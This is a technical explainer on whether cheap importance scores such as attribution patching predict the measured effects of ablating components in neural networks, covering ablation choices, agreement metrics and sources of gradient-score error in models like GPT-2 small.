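# Whether cheap importance scores predict what happens when a component of a neural network is disabled

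## Components, ablations and the scores meant to replace them

A trained neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many small units arranged in layers. To learn what a unit contributes, researchers disable it, run the network again and record how much the output changes. This is called ablation, after the practice in physiology of removing tissue to see what an animal can no longer do. Interpretability researchers use it to locate the parts of a network behind a given behaviour. Engineers use it to choose what to delete when they want a smaller network, and people concerned with hardware faults or tampering use it to look for the parts whose failure would do the most damage.

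Ablation tests one unit at a time, so testing every unit in a large network takes a lot of computation. Methods that need less computation use one or a few runs of the whole network to give each unit an importance score, which estimates what ablating that unit would show. Judging these estimates requires deciding what counts as a unit, which number represents the network's output, and which ablation experiment the score should predict, and papers differ on all three.

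### Components

A component is any part of a network that can be disabled separately. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for image classifiers, the usual component is the filter, a small grid of weights that slides over the image or the previous layer's output and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Setting the filter's weights to zero disables it. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, counted 2,306 filters in ResNet-18, a small classifier, and 22,720 in the larger ResNet-50. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network. For a vision transformer, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry treated single rows of the weight matrices as components, which gave 82,944 components.

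Language models are transformers, and their layout makes ablation easy to describe. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Attention layers contain several attention heads, each of which moves information from one token position to another. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so one can remove a single head's output without changing the others in that layer. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, sit between the attention layers and work on each position separately. An MLP layer typically has four times as many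 neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes ablation as a switch on each head's term:

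attention output = Σᵢ ξᵢ hᵢ Wᵢ

Here hᵢ is the result of head i, Wᵢ is the head's slice of the output matrix, and ξᵢ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is off. Setting ξᵢ to 0 removes the term from the stream, which changes the input to every later layer. Ablation therefore measures a component's total effect, which includes both its direct effect on the output and its effects through later components. The effect also depends on the replacement value, which can be zero or, as common alternatives, an average value or the value from another input.

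### Output metrics and the IOI task

The effect of an ablation is the change it causes in some number computed from the network's output. For a language model, the obvious choice is the loss, which is the negative log probability of the correct next token. Other choices are the probability itself, the accuracy, and the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Shah and colleagues use a similar measure for images, the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes.

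The same model can look almost perfect or middling on the same prompts, depending on the metric. This happens on indirect object identification (IOI), the task that most of this literature uses as its test bed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They built the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and tested GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. Over 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but it gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small in its own run of the task.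 Its reasons for choosing IOI partly explain why the task has stayed in use: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with an earlier account of the mechanism.

That account, from Wang and colleagues, involves 26 heads. Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Other heads detect that "John" occurs twice and steer the name movers away from it. A few negative name movers make the right answer less likely.

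Each metric distorts an intervention's effect differently. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log probability flattens out once the answer is nearly certain. Accuracy changes only when a contribution changes the model's answer, so that contribution gets all the credit and the others get none. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because it is close to linear in the residual stream and so reflects partial contributions. However, a corrupted prompt makes the model favour the wrong answer, so an intervention that merely damages the model and flattens its output also narrows the wrong answer's lead, which looks like an improvement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the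 whole output distribution has moved, so it doesn't distinguish help from harm and includes changes unrelated to the task.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, intervened on every head of GPT-2 small, averaged over 500 IOI prompts, and flagged a head when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. With swapped names as the contrast, the probability metric flagged one of the two negative name movers and the logit difference flagged both. Neither metric flagged more than one of the three name movers. Approximation can't explain the missed name movers, because the effect of every head was measured directly, so a score that takes less compute would miss them too, even if it reproduced these measurements exactly.

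### What exhaustive measurement costs

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the measured effect of a component c on a prompt x in a form that covers most cases:

I(c; x) = L(M(x) with c set to a′) − L(M(x))

M is the model, L is the output metric and a′ is the replacement activation. In activation patching, a′ is the activation of component c on a contrasting prompt. For IOI, Nanda's *Attribution Patching* changes the second "John" to "Mary". This flips the correct answer and leaves everything else the same, so only components sensitive to the swap show an effect. In zero ablation, a′ is 0. Both methods require rerunning the model from c onwards, once per component.

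The number of components grows quickly as a network is divided more finely. Kramár and colleagues count a neuron at each token position as a separate node, which gives DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B 2.7 billion such nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Measuring each node's effect directly takes a separate forward pass. At a hundred passes a second, testing them all would take about ten months for one pair of prompts and one metric. Attribution patching, the best-known low-compute score, covers all the nodes with two forward passes and one backward pass.

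Nanda works out a smaller case. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a 100-token prompt gives 120,000 combinations of head and position. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes roughly four forward passes in total and is 30,000 times faster than patching each combination. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because one could patch each head at all positions together and then split up only the heads that turn out to matter. The speed-up also stops mattering when there are few components, since a sweep over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes only 144 runs per prompt. Kramár and colleagues likewise say their method would bring no benefit for whole layers on short prompts. Importance scores therefore save the most compute with fine-grained components, large models and long inputs, where hardly anyone can check the scores in full.

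### The families of score

In the formulas below, a is the component's activation on the prompt, W is its weights, and o is the vector it adds to the residual stream at the last position. u₁ and u₂ are the unembedding vectors of the right and wrong answers.

| Score | Formula | Runs per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times activation change (attribution patching) | (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a | two forward, one backward |
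| The same for zero ablation | −a · ∂L/∂a | one forward, one backward |
| Gradient norm of the weights | ‖∂L/∂W‖ | one forward, one backward |
| Activation size | ‖a‖ | one forward |
| Direct contribution | o · (u₁ − u₂) | one forward |

The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the metric changes for small changes in the activation. Backpropagation computes it for every activation in the network in a single backward pass. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation that an ablation would cause gives an estimate of the ablation's effect on the metric. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the prompt and 0.5 on the contrasting one, and the gradient is 0.3, the estimate is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.3 = −0.45 for patching and (0 − 2.0) × 0.3 = −0.6 for zero ablation. These estimates are exact if the gradient stays at 0.3 as the activation moves to its new value, and any error comes from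 the gradient changing along the way.

Kramár and colleagues trace the formula to Nanda and to work on convolutional networks by Figurnov and by Molchanov in 2016 and 2017. Nanda starts from the corrupted prompt and moves activations towards their clean values, using the gradient from the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues start from the clean prompt and do the reverse. These two versions estimate the results of different experiments, so they need not agree. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the connections between components instead of the components. Shah and colleagues use a version for weights, which multiplies the gradient with respect to a filter's weights by the change that the ablation makes to them. In Nanda's experience, the approximation is decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for an entire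 residual stream.

The gradient norm of a component's weights measures how sharply the metric would respond to a small change in those weights in the worst direction. An ablation is usually a larger change in a different direction, and the score doesn't account for its size. A filter whose weights are already close to zero can have a steep gradient, and so a high score, even though zeroing it would change almost nothing.

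Activation size has the opposite flaw. It measures how large a component's output is, but not whether any later layer uses that output. It also doesn't depend on an output metric, so for a given set of inputs, a component gets the same score whatever the task.

Direct contribution relies on the residual stream being a sum of what the components write. The logits are close to a linear function of that sum (the final normalisation layer adds a scale factor), so one can measure how far the vector written by a single component points towards "Mary" and away from "John". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents this method, direct logit attribution, as a measure of direct effect, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out versions for heads, feed-forward blocks and single neurons. The method omits any effect that passes through later components. In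 the IOI circuit, for example, some heads steer the name movers away from "John" by changing where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues found a large direct effect on the logit difference in only a few heads of the final layers, so a screen by direct contribution alone would probably rank the steering heads low.

### Which effect the score should predict

Ablating a component on one prompt gives its exact effect on that prompt, but the result counts as a low-compute importance score when it is used to estimate anything broader. Papers on importance scores have at least four different targets.

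The narrowest is the effect on one input, I(c; x) as defined above. Most checks of attribution patching use it, because measuring the true value takes just one run per component.

The next step is to average I(c; x) over a distribution of inputs, such as all IOI prompts. Effects of opposite sign can cancel in this average. If a head raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is 0 and its average absolute effect is 1. Both are defensible definitions of importance. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging for the true effect but before averaging for their estimate, so that estimates of opposite sign don't cancel. The precaution is sensible, but it means this head would get a high score and a true effect of 0 even if every estimate were perfect.

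A third target is the effect when other components are also gone. For a set S of components already removed, it is

I(c; x, S) = L(M(x) without S and c) − L(M(x) without S)

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difficulty with an OR gate, where either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing one has no effect while the other is intact, but destroys the behaviour once the other is gone. Even a complete list of single ablations would not show this, and real language models do have backup components of this kind. Shah and colleagues disable random sets of 5 or 10% of all components and test how well the sum of individual scores predicts the result. Their baseline scores include single ablation, called "leave-one-out", which other studies use as the ground truth.

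Pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting parts of it, often has another target, the loss after the remaining weights have been trained further. Removing a component may do serious damage that a short round of retraining can mostly undo. All the scores in the table describe the network before any retraining, so they help predict this target only if the immediate damage correlates with the damage that remains after retraining.

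### Measures of agreement

There are several ways to express how well the scores for a set of components match their measured effects, and they can give very different impressions of the same data. The following example uses five invented components, with all values absolute.

| Component | Measured effect | Score | Rank by effect | Rank by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
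| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |

Component A matters nearly four times as much as B, and the score understates it sixfold.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two columns of ranks. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a component's two ranks and n is the number of components. Here that is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of component pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so it equals 0.8. Both correlations are excellent by the usual standards, but someone who could measure only one component would measure B and never learn about A.

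Top-k overlap is the share of the k truly largest components that are also among the k highest scores. In the table, it is 0% for k = 1 and 100% for k = 2. The Pearson correlation, which Shah and colleagues use, is computed from values rather than ranks, and here it is 0.49, low enough to indicate a problem. Relative error is the size of the error divided by the true effect, and for A it is 83%. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use a variant they call top-5 relative error, which is the mean absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. It is 18% for the table, but five moderate errors could give the same figure, so it can't show on its own that the score for one component was badly wrong.

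ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a cut-off effect above which a component counts as important. It is the probability that a randomly chosen important component scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. With a cut-off of 1.0, only A is important. It outscores three of the other four components, so the area is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, B is important too, and the area is 1.0.

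With more components, rank correlation becomes even less sensitive to one bad miss. Suppose a score puts 143 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small in the correct order but drops the most important head to 27th place. Spearman's correlation is then 0.999 and Kendall's 0.995. Zhang and Wang describe a similar drop in GPT-2. Head 11 in layer 4, which takes part in detecting the repeated name in IOI, ranks 7th by activation patching and 27th by attribution patching, which understates its effect by a factor of 4.4.

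The correlation also depends on which components researchers test. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports mean within-layer Spearman correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 for its score across five Pythia language models. It tested five components per layer, chosen to span the range of scores. The table above has five components too, and there the score misranked the top one despite a correlation of 0.9. Components with widely spaced scores are also easier to rank than components with nearly equal ones.

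When scores are used only to choose which components to ablate, false negatives are worse than false positives. Ablating an unimportant component with a high score wastes one run, but that run reveals the mistake. If an important component has a low score, nobody finds it unless they ablate far enough down the list. Kramár and colleagues base their main metric on this asymmetry. They ablate components in order of score and count the forward passes, including those used to compute the scores, needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. Beyond the passes used for scoring, finding component A takes two ablations and finding the head in layer 4 takes 27.

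## How the choice of ablation changes the effect to be predicted

The definition of a measured effect, I(c; x), does not specify the replacement value a′, and the choice of a′ can change the result more than tenfold. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between 9 and 11 around a mean of 10, and later layers add half of it to the output. On an input where the activation is 11, zero ablation lowers the output by 5.5. Mean ablation replaces 11 with 10 and lowers the output by 0.5. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input, so it lowers the output by between 0 and 1.

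Zero ablation measures the neuron's total contribution. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, 10, and removes only what varies from input to input. Suppose a second neuron varies between −3 and 3 around a mean of 0, and later layers also add half of its activation. When its activation is 3, both methods change the output by 1.5. The first neuron therefore ranks above the second under zero ablation but below it under mean ablation.

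Averaging over inputs doesn't remove the disagreement. The table gives the mean squared change in the output, assuming each neuron takes its two extreme values equally often. μ is the neuron's mean, σ² is its variance, and w is the weight that later layers apply to it, which is one half in both cases.

| Ablation | Mean squared change | Neuron at 9 or 11 | Neuron at −3 or 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
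| Zero | w²(μ² + σ²) | 25.25 | 2.25 |
| Mean | w²σ² | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Resample | 2w²σ² | 0.5 | 4.5 |

When the later layers are linear, mean and resample ablation always rank neurons the same way, and only zero ablation depends on μ. Trained networks aren't linear, so mean and resample ablation can also rank neurons differently.

Researchers disagree on whether an ablation should remove the constant part of a component's output as well as the part that varies with the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Nanda's argument against zero ablation. If a head adds 100 to the residual stream on every input, zeroing it may do great damage even though its output carries no information about the input. In that paper's model, mean ablation of the first layer's heads raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025),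 a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used zero ablation because it removes both parts, and because the mean ablations tried there often barely separated groups of heads. The second reason is weak, since a sharper separation between groups may just reflect differences in their constant parts.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from a different question: how well could the model have done on a task without the component? They replace its activation with the constant that does the least damage:

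a* = arg minₐ E[ℓ(M(x) with c set to a, M(x))]

E is the average over the task's inputs, and ℓ is the ablated model's loss measured against the intact model's predictions. No formula gives a* directly, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean activation.

Their reason is that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried about x, which is the loss they want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then process x as if it were a different input, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how large the second kind of harm can be. Pythia 2.8B was tested on naming an athlete's sport, with three possible answers. Mean ablation of the whole model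 left accuracy at roughly 33%, which is chance. Resampling from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport left it at 0%, because the new activations favored a wrong answer.

Optimal ablation gives the smallest effect of any method that chooses its replacement independently of the input x, which includes zero, mean and resample ablation. This is because the expected loss of any such method is an average of the losses from fixed constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Li and Janson conclude that when another of these methods measures a larger effect, the excess is due to spoofing.

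One study compared six ablation methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces each activation with its value on the same prompt with different, randomly chosen names. This limits spoofing because most of the prompt stays the same, but it requires a suitable contrasting prompt for every input.

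| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect is damage that a better constant would have avoided. Whether all of that damage counts as spoofing depends on the purpose of the ablation. For the neuron that takes the values 9 and 11, the constant with the least squared error is 10, so optimal ablation gives an effect of 0.25 and excludes the other 25 as an artefact. An engineer who deletes the neuron gets the full effect of 25.25 unless she adds the constant back elsewhere.

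### Disagreement in trained models

Zero ablation is reputed to be the harshest method, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) supports this. Maintaining performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The paper suggests that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later, relevant ones unfamiliar inputs.

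But the reputation doesn't hold for every component. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared zero ablation with swapping in the component's activation from another prompt of similar difficulty. It measured each effect as the mean squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice the variance of that difference across prompts. For the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the swap had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing on factual recall. The paper's figures imply effects of about 0.18 for the swap, 0.11 for mean ablation and 0.08 for zero ablation, so zeroing had the smallest effect. In one case, the layer's output for "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" was replaced with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", and the right answer fell from 1st place to 95th. Later layers apparently use this output to determine what kind of fact to supply, so the wrong information does more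 harm than none. On IOI, however, zeroing the same layer had a larger effect than swapping it.

On factual recall, Guo and colleagues rank this layer 1st of 24 attention and MLP layers by the swap, but 9th by zero ablation and 13th by AtP*, Kramár and colleagues' refinement of attribution patching. The difference in rank is less certain than the difference in effect, because the layer also ranks first under zero and mean ablation in an appendix. The way the paper scores the baselines may therefore explain part of the difference in rank.

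Other experiments found little difference between methods. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) reports statistically insignificant differences between zero and mean ablation in a vision transformer, and slightly more damage from resampling. Nearly all the variation in performance came from the choice of neurons. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the components identified as necessary for a prediction gave results within seven percentage points of each other under zero, mean and resample ablation. But when only those components were kept and all the others were replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. It survived more often with zeros partly because zeroing everything else also removes the components that push the model away from that prediction.

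Both studies measured performance after removing groups of components. Two ablation methods can cause the same total damage but rank individual components differently, so these results don't contradict the correlation of 0.590 on IOI. They suggest that the replacement value matters less when the removed components are clearly necessary.

Evaluations of circuits, the sets of components that supposedly carry out a task, are more sensitive to how they are done. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their IOI circuit and found that the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement value, the token positions and whether they ablated whole components or the connections between them, and some combinations gave figures above 100% or below 0%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt also gave much higher figures than calculating one percentage from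 the average logit differences.

### The contrasting prompt and the metric

In activation patching, the contrasting prompt determines the replacement value. In the comparison described earlier, Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in the IOI prompt, and patching flagged at most one of the three name mover heads. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method flagged all three. They attribute this to the two changes tracing different information, with new names in the first two positions leading patching to highlight the heads that process the names themselves.

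When a prompt has no natural contrast, a common way to corrupt it is to add random noise to a token's embedding. On intact prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise added to the second "John", they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the heads that steer them away from "John" recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise seems to have damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information. In GPT-2 XL, on factual recall, the peak effect of restoring MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject.

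Their data also show why the probability metric missed one of the two negative name movers. Patching in this experiment restores a component's original activation in a corrupted run. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in that run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, whereas a logit has no lower limit. The cut-off for flagging a head was about −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022.

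Restoring components in a corrupted run (denoising) can also rank them differently from corrupting them in an intact run (noising). In the OR gate described earlier, restoring either component brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one changes nothing. When the behaviour requires both components, corrupting either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to later work.

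### When every patch flips a decision and no ablation does

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree about an entire set of components. The proof uses an idealised model in which a network makes a yes-or-no decision by the sign of a sum:

s(x) = s₀(x) + q₁(x) + … + qₙ(x)

Here qᵢ(x) is the contribution of component i, and s₀(x) is everything else. When s is negative on a receiver input and positive on a donor input, patching component i from the donor to the receiver changes the receiver's s by qᵢ(donor) − qᵢ(receiver). Ablating the component on the receiver changes s by −qᵢ(receiver), and neither change bounds the other.

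For the extreme case, let s(receiver) = −1, and let each of two or more components contribute −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor. Patching any one of them adds 1.5, which raises s to 0.5 and flips the decision. Zero-ablating any one adds only 0.5, which leaves s at −0.5 and the decision unchanged. Every component would therefore look decisive under patching and dispensable under zero ablation. Mean ablation over this pair of inputs would also leave the decision unchanged, since replacing −0.5 with the average of 0.25 adds only 0.75. In the opposite case, a component contributes −2 on both inputs, so patching it has no effect, but zero-ablating it flips the decision.

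The theorem applies only when each component adds its contribution along a fixed direction, the final decision depends linearly on the total, and removing a component leaves everything else unchanged. Transformers generally violate the last condition, because removing a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Self-repair, in which later components offset part of the damage, could widen the gap between patching and ablation, but the theorem holds without it.

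Patching and ablation differ in Khemais's theorem because patching inserts the donor's value and ablation inserts nothing. Khemais presents the theorem as a contrast between patching activations and editing weights, but another result in the same paper supports the explanation based on the replacement value. Removing part of one component's output by editing its weights gives exactly the same downstream activations as removing it during the run. In five small trained networks, the two methods agreed to within 0.00001 logits.

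The tests used small transformers trained to look up values in a list of key–value pairs, where a marker indicated whether the key was in a format that had to be decoded first. In one network, patching the first MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases. Removing the directions in that layer's output that distinguished the two formats had a smaller effect, but still broke 43% of the answers. This result covers only one component, so the case in which many components all flip the answer under patching and none do under ablation remains a mathematical construction.

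Khemais also tested how well the idealised model predicted the effects of 39 ablations, some of one component and some of several. The more an ablation disturbed other components' contributions, the worse the prediction was (Spearman correlation −0.83). A cut-off that cleanly separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed when he added the other 25. The size of the disturbance is a rough guide to how far to trust the idealised model, but these results don't provide a threshold that would apply to other networks.

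### The agreement a score can reach

A low-compute score could in principle match one kind of ablation perfectly, but it would then fail to match any kind that ranks components differently. If a score reproduced the zero-ablation ranking of GPT-2 small's components on IOI, its rank correlation with counterfactual ablation would be only 0.590. A compromise score could correlate better with counterfactual ablation by correlating less well with zero ablation, up to a limit. When two rankings have a correlation of r, no third ranking can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both. This limit is 0.89 for zero and counterfactual ablation, and 0.96 for mean and counterfactual ablation, where r = 0.825. These figures come from one small model and one task, and they apply only to rank correlation.

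The ceiling applies fully to scores that don't use a replacement value, such as activation size, because they rank components the same way for every kind of ablation. For the neuron whose activation is 9 or 11, activation size is about 10, which predicts the effect of zero ablation fairly well but that of mean ablation poorly. Attribution patching includes the replacement value in its formula, so it can give a separate estimate for each kind of ablation.

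Miller and colleagues describe a case where such a mismatch looked like a failure of the scores. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights other researchers had compiled from a known program. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so resampling it changes nothing, but zeroing it breaks the program. An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and found that three search methods, one of them a gradient score, failed to recover the whole circuit. All three methods used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues applied them to individual connections and compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

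Disagreement between ablations can therefore explain a low correlation only when the score and the test use different replacements. If both use the same replacement, prompts and metric, the remaining error comes from the score.

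## Mathematical analysis of gradient scores

Calculus gives an exact expression for the error that a gradient score makes when the gradient changes on the way to the new activation. Let L(a) be the output metric as a function of one component's activation a on a fixed prompt, let δ = a′ − a, and let g be the gradient at a. The measured effect is then Δ = L(a + δ) − L(a), and the attribution patching estimate is g · δ. Zhang and Wang write the error as a Taylor expansion:

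Δ − g · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of L. An attention head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers per position, so its H has 64 rows and 64 columns. The entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope of L along number i changes when number j changes. The quadratic form δᵀHδ is the sum of δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ over all i and j, and measures how sharply L curves in the direction of the patch. Φ(δ) is the remainder, which accounts for changes in the curvature as the output moves by δ.

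In this expansion, if a disturbance covers a fraction t of the distance δ, the first-order estimate is multiplied by t and the quadratic term by t², so the relative error shrinks roughly in proportion to t. A score can therefore predict the effect of slight noise in a component's output very well and still be useless for predicting the effect of deleting the component.

### Saturation

An attention head compares a query vector at one position with a key vector at every position it can read from. This gives one score per position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid of its score. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is nearly flat for large positive and large negative inputs and steep in between.

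Suppose a patch moves the input of a sigmoid from 5 to −5. The output falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.987. The slope at 5 is only 0.00665, so the first-order estimate is 0.00665 × (−10) = −0.066, about one-fifteenth of the actual change. If the input moves only from 5 to 4.9, the output changes by −0.00070 and the estimate is −0.00066, which is only 5% too small. Taking the gradient from the corrupted prompt doesn't help here, because the slope at −5 is the same as at 5.

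Their AtP* method fixes this for queries and keys by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For queries, the procedure is:

1. Run the contrasting prompt and store its queries.
2. Run the original prompt and store its keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the new queries with the original keys to get the weights that each patched query would produce.
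4. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

Keys are harder, because one key affects the weights of every later query. Recomputing a full softmax for each key and query takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but a shortcut reduces this to the square. Changing one key changes only one score per query, and the other positions keep their weights in the same proportions. If the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first falls to 0.4, the other two must share 0.6 in the ratio two to one, so they become 0.4 and 0.2. The shortcut therefore computes the changed position's new weight with a sigmoid and rescales the rest. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

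In the sigmoid example, this replaces −0.066 with the true change of −0.987. The estimate still assumes that the metric responds linearly to the attention weights. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues avoid part of the problem more simply by treating the neuron's output, rather than the input to its activation function, as the component. The patch has the same effect either way, but the metric is closer to linear in the output.

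### Cancellation

A nearly accurate gradient can also greatly underestimate a component's total effect when its direct and indirect effects almost cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 on the metric and an indirect effect, through later layers, of −0.95. Its total effect is 0.05. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 5%, it estimates the indirect effect as −0.9975 and the total as 0.0025, which is one twentieth of the true value.

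The remedy in AtP*, called GradDrop, uses the fact that the total gradient is a sum over all routes from the component to the output. Setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero removes every route through that layer. GradDrop does this for each of the network's N layers in turn and adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It then divides the sum by N − 1 rather than N, because dropping the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

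In a 12-layer network where the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, dropping that layer leaves an estimate of 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.0025. The final score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.0025)/11 = 0.093, which is nearly twice the true effect but far better for screening than 0.0025. In a 36-layer network, the same component would score only 0.031 because the one informative estimate is averaged with more uninformative ones.

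GradDrop would give a similar score to a component whose routes really do cancel, leaving a true total effect of zero. Detecting this false positive takes one run. The method also needs a backward pass for each layer, although reusing intermediate results cuts the computation to about half of that. Kramár and colleagues argue that the score should usually rise when there is cancellation and stay about the same otherwise, but they don't prove that it always will.

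They tested the cancellation explanation on three neurons in Pythia-12B whose importance attribution patching had badly underestimated and GradDrop had corrected. Two fit the explanation well, with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Cancellation also depends on the pair of prompts, and GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs.

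### Softmax redistribution

Attention can also produce a near-zero gradient that correctly predicts the effect of removing one component but misses the effect of removing two together. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that assigns weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If an ablation removes one of the two large attention scores, the softmax shifts the lost weight to the other position, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores shifts the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0.

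The gradient of the output z with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where sₖ is the weight on position k and gₖ is the gradient with respect to that weight. Raising one score takes weight from all other positions, so only the differences between positions count. In the example, g₁ and g₂ are equal and s₃ is zero, which makes the gradient zero for both large scores. Edin and colleagues prove the general version: when all positions with a weight above some small threshold contribute equally, the gradient with respect to each of their scores is at most proportional to that threshold.

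They call the zero gradient an underestimate, which is true for the joint ablation. But the gradient exactly matches the measured effect of removing either score alone, which is also zero. The second-order term is zero too, so adding it doesn't change the estimate. Redistribution therefore differs from saturation, where the gradient misestimates the effect of a single ablation.

Their remedy changes the backward pass to approximate what would happen if several scores changed together. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but computes the softmax gradients at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. Suppose the weights are 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001. Doubling the temperature changes them to 0.489, 0.489 and 0.022. In the term that compares the first position with the third, s₁s₃(g₁ − g₃), the factor s₁s₃ rises from 0.0005 to 0.0107, about 21 times as much. The influential scores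 now get a noticeable gradient because the third position, which carries a different value, has more weight.

Edin and colleagues add two other modifications, one of which treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Normally, when an ablation shrinks the residual stream, normalisation scales up what remains, which offsets part of the damage. Freezing the factor leaves this compensation out of the score, so when the compensation does occur, the score moves further from the measured effect of a single ablation.

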